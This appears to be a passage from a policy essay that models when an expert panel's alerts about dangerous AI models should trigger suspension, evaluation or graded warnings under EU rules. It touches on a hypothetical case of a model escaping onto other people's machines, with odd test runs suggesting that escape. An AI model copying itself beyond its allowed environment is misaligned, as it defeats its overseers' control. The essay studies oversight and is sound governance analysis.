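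With the figures above, a 30% chance that an alert is right is enough to justify a suspension. But if only 2% of the models were dangerous, the experts would raise 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The chance that an alert was right would fall to 14%, which is too low to justify a suspension. Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, so it would be rash to suspend a model automatically after a vote.

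A second check helps a great deal. Suppose the AI Office evaluates each of the 135 flagged models and makes errors at the same rates as the panel, but independently of it. The chance that a model is dangerous then rises from 30% to 77% if the evaluation confirms the alert, and falls to about 9% if it doesn't. These results lie on opposite sides of the 20% threshold, so the decision would depend on the evaluation.

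Evaluating flagged models first, and suspending only those that fail, would also save money. It would bring a net benefit of about €430 million per alert, compared with about €240 million for suspending every flagged model at once. This assumes that nothing terrible happens during the evaluation, which is why unattended programming tasks would be blocked in the meantime. It also assumes that the researchers' tests and the AI Office's evaluation fail for different reasons. If the AI Office used the researchers' faulty test environment, it would repeat their mistake and be more confident in the wrong result.

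The same arithmetic applies to the stranger's lawsuit. An alert with a 30% chance of being right would probably not show by itself that a defect was "likely", but the damage to her computer would be further evidence.

### What the sums leave out

The threshold depends mostly on L, the figure experts know least about. If somebody estimates the loss at €5 trillion instead of €5 billion, suspension is worth its cost at a probability of 0.02%. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify almost anything this way, so the panel should have to defend its estimate of the harm as carefully as its estimate of the probability.

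Some losses, such as deaths or the collapse of public trust in hospitals' computers, have no sensible price. Some are also irreversible, since a copy of a model that has escaped onto other people's machines may never be recovered, whereas a suspended model can return the next week. This favours acting somewhat earlier than the formula suggests. The formula also adds together everyone's gains and losses, although the developer and its customers bear the losses from a suspension and strangers receive most of the benefit.

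False alarms can also make later alerts less effective. A bank that has twice stopped its programming tasks for nothing may leave them running the third time. If this halved the share of the loss that a suspension prevents, from 50% to 25%, the threshold for suspending a model would double to 40%. The panel could limit this effect by withdrawing mistaken alerts promptly and as publicly as it raised them.

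The share of its alerts that prove right is a poor measure of the panel, however, because a panel that wanted a perfect record would wait until it was certain. By then the developer might already have disclosed the escape. A large majority of false alarms is acceptable if an alert requires only a written reply and an evaluation, but it would be intolerable if every alert took a model off the market.

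### Would the experts still warn?

Heavier consequences would also change how members vote. At present, a member who supports an alert risks an embarrassing correction. If the alert could suspend a model at a cost of €500 million, members would be right to want much more evidence before supporting it. But under the European Commission's rules, only three members can read a developer's records, so the others would have to vote for a suspension on their colleagues' word. Alerts with heavier consequences would therefore require more members to see the evidence, perhaps in a secure reading room, which would increase the risk of a leak.

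The European Commission publishes a list of members and their interests, which lets outsiders check their independence but would also show developers' lobbyists whom to approach. Members whose research involves testing models need access that developers can refuse, and some may hope to work for a developer after their two-year term. A developer could also search a critic's declaration of interests for an omission and demand the critic's dismissal, which the regulation allows if a member breaks the rules on independence.

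Panel members could also be sued over an alert, and the panel's regulation has no provision for protecting them from legal claims or paying their costs. A claim over an honest and careful alert would probably fail, but a member might spend two years defending against it. A 2024 EU directive helps people who speak out on public matters get manifestly unfounded cross-border claims dismissed early, but it is unclear whether a confidential alert would qualify. The Commission could address this by promising to pay the legal costs of any member who voted in good faith.

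Fear of the courts may lead experts to warn more rather than less. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for reassuring residents of L'Aquila shortly before an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Higher courts later cleared the scientists, but after such a case an expert might well decide to warn about everything.

### Votes, hearings and grades

A higher voting threshold is the obvious way to guard against weak alerts. Suppose it cut the share of safe models that the panel flags from 10% to 3%, and the share of dangerous ones from 80% to 60%. About half of all alerts would then be right, instead of 30%, but out of every 1,000 models, the panel would miss 20 dangerous ones instead of 10. That trade-off may be acceptable when an alert leads to a suspension, but not when it leads to a letter.

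A higher threshold would also make lobbying easier. If an alert needs 31 of 60 votes, a developer has to persuade 30 members not to vote for it. If it needed 40, persuading 21 would be enough. The panel could instead set different thresholds for different consequences, as the European Systemic Risk Board does for warnings and recommendations.

Giving the developer a right to reply before the panel votes would catch some mistakes early. Holt could have told the panel at once that a monitoring tool explained two of the three runs. But the developer would also gain time to replace the suspected version or call panel members before the vote. A prior hearing adds little when an alert requires only a reply, because the developer can make its case in that reply. If publication or a restriction may follow, giving the developer two days' notice seems fair and worth the risk.

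The panel could also say how sure it is. The ESRB's founding law calls for a colour-coded system that shows the level of risk behind a warning. For AI models, the grade could describe the strength of the evidence, separately from whether the matter is urgent:

| Grade | What the panel must have | Votes | Hearing first? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A reason to suspect a risk | 20 | No | The developer replies |
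| Concern | A result that somebody else has reproduced | 31 | No | The developer replies and takes precautions; a poor reply leads to an assessment |
| Danger | Evidence that serious harm is likely | 40 | Yes, two days | The AI Office decides within three days whether to restrict the model |

An alert about the three odd runs would start at the lowest grade, a question. It would become a concern if another laboratory saw the same traffic, and a danger if an evaluation confirmed the escape. The panel may add more specific procedures to its own rules, which might be enough to introduce the higher threshold and the hearing. Adding the question grade would require a change to the regulation, because 20 votes are too few for a qualified alert today.

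Grading alerts may also lead developers to ignore those graded "question", and panel members who notice this may vote for "danger" to get attention. The panel could discourage both by publishing each year how many alerts of each grade had proved right. If one in ten "question" alerts had identified a real fault, a developer would find it hard to justify ignoring the next one.
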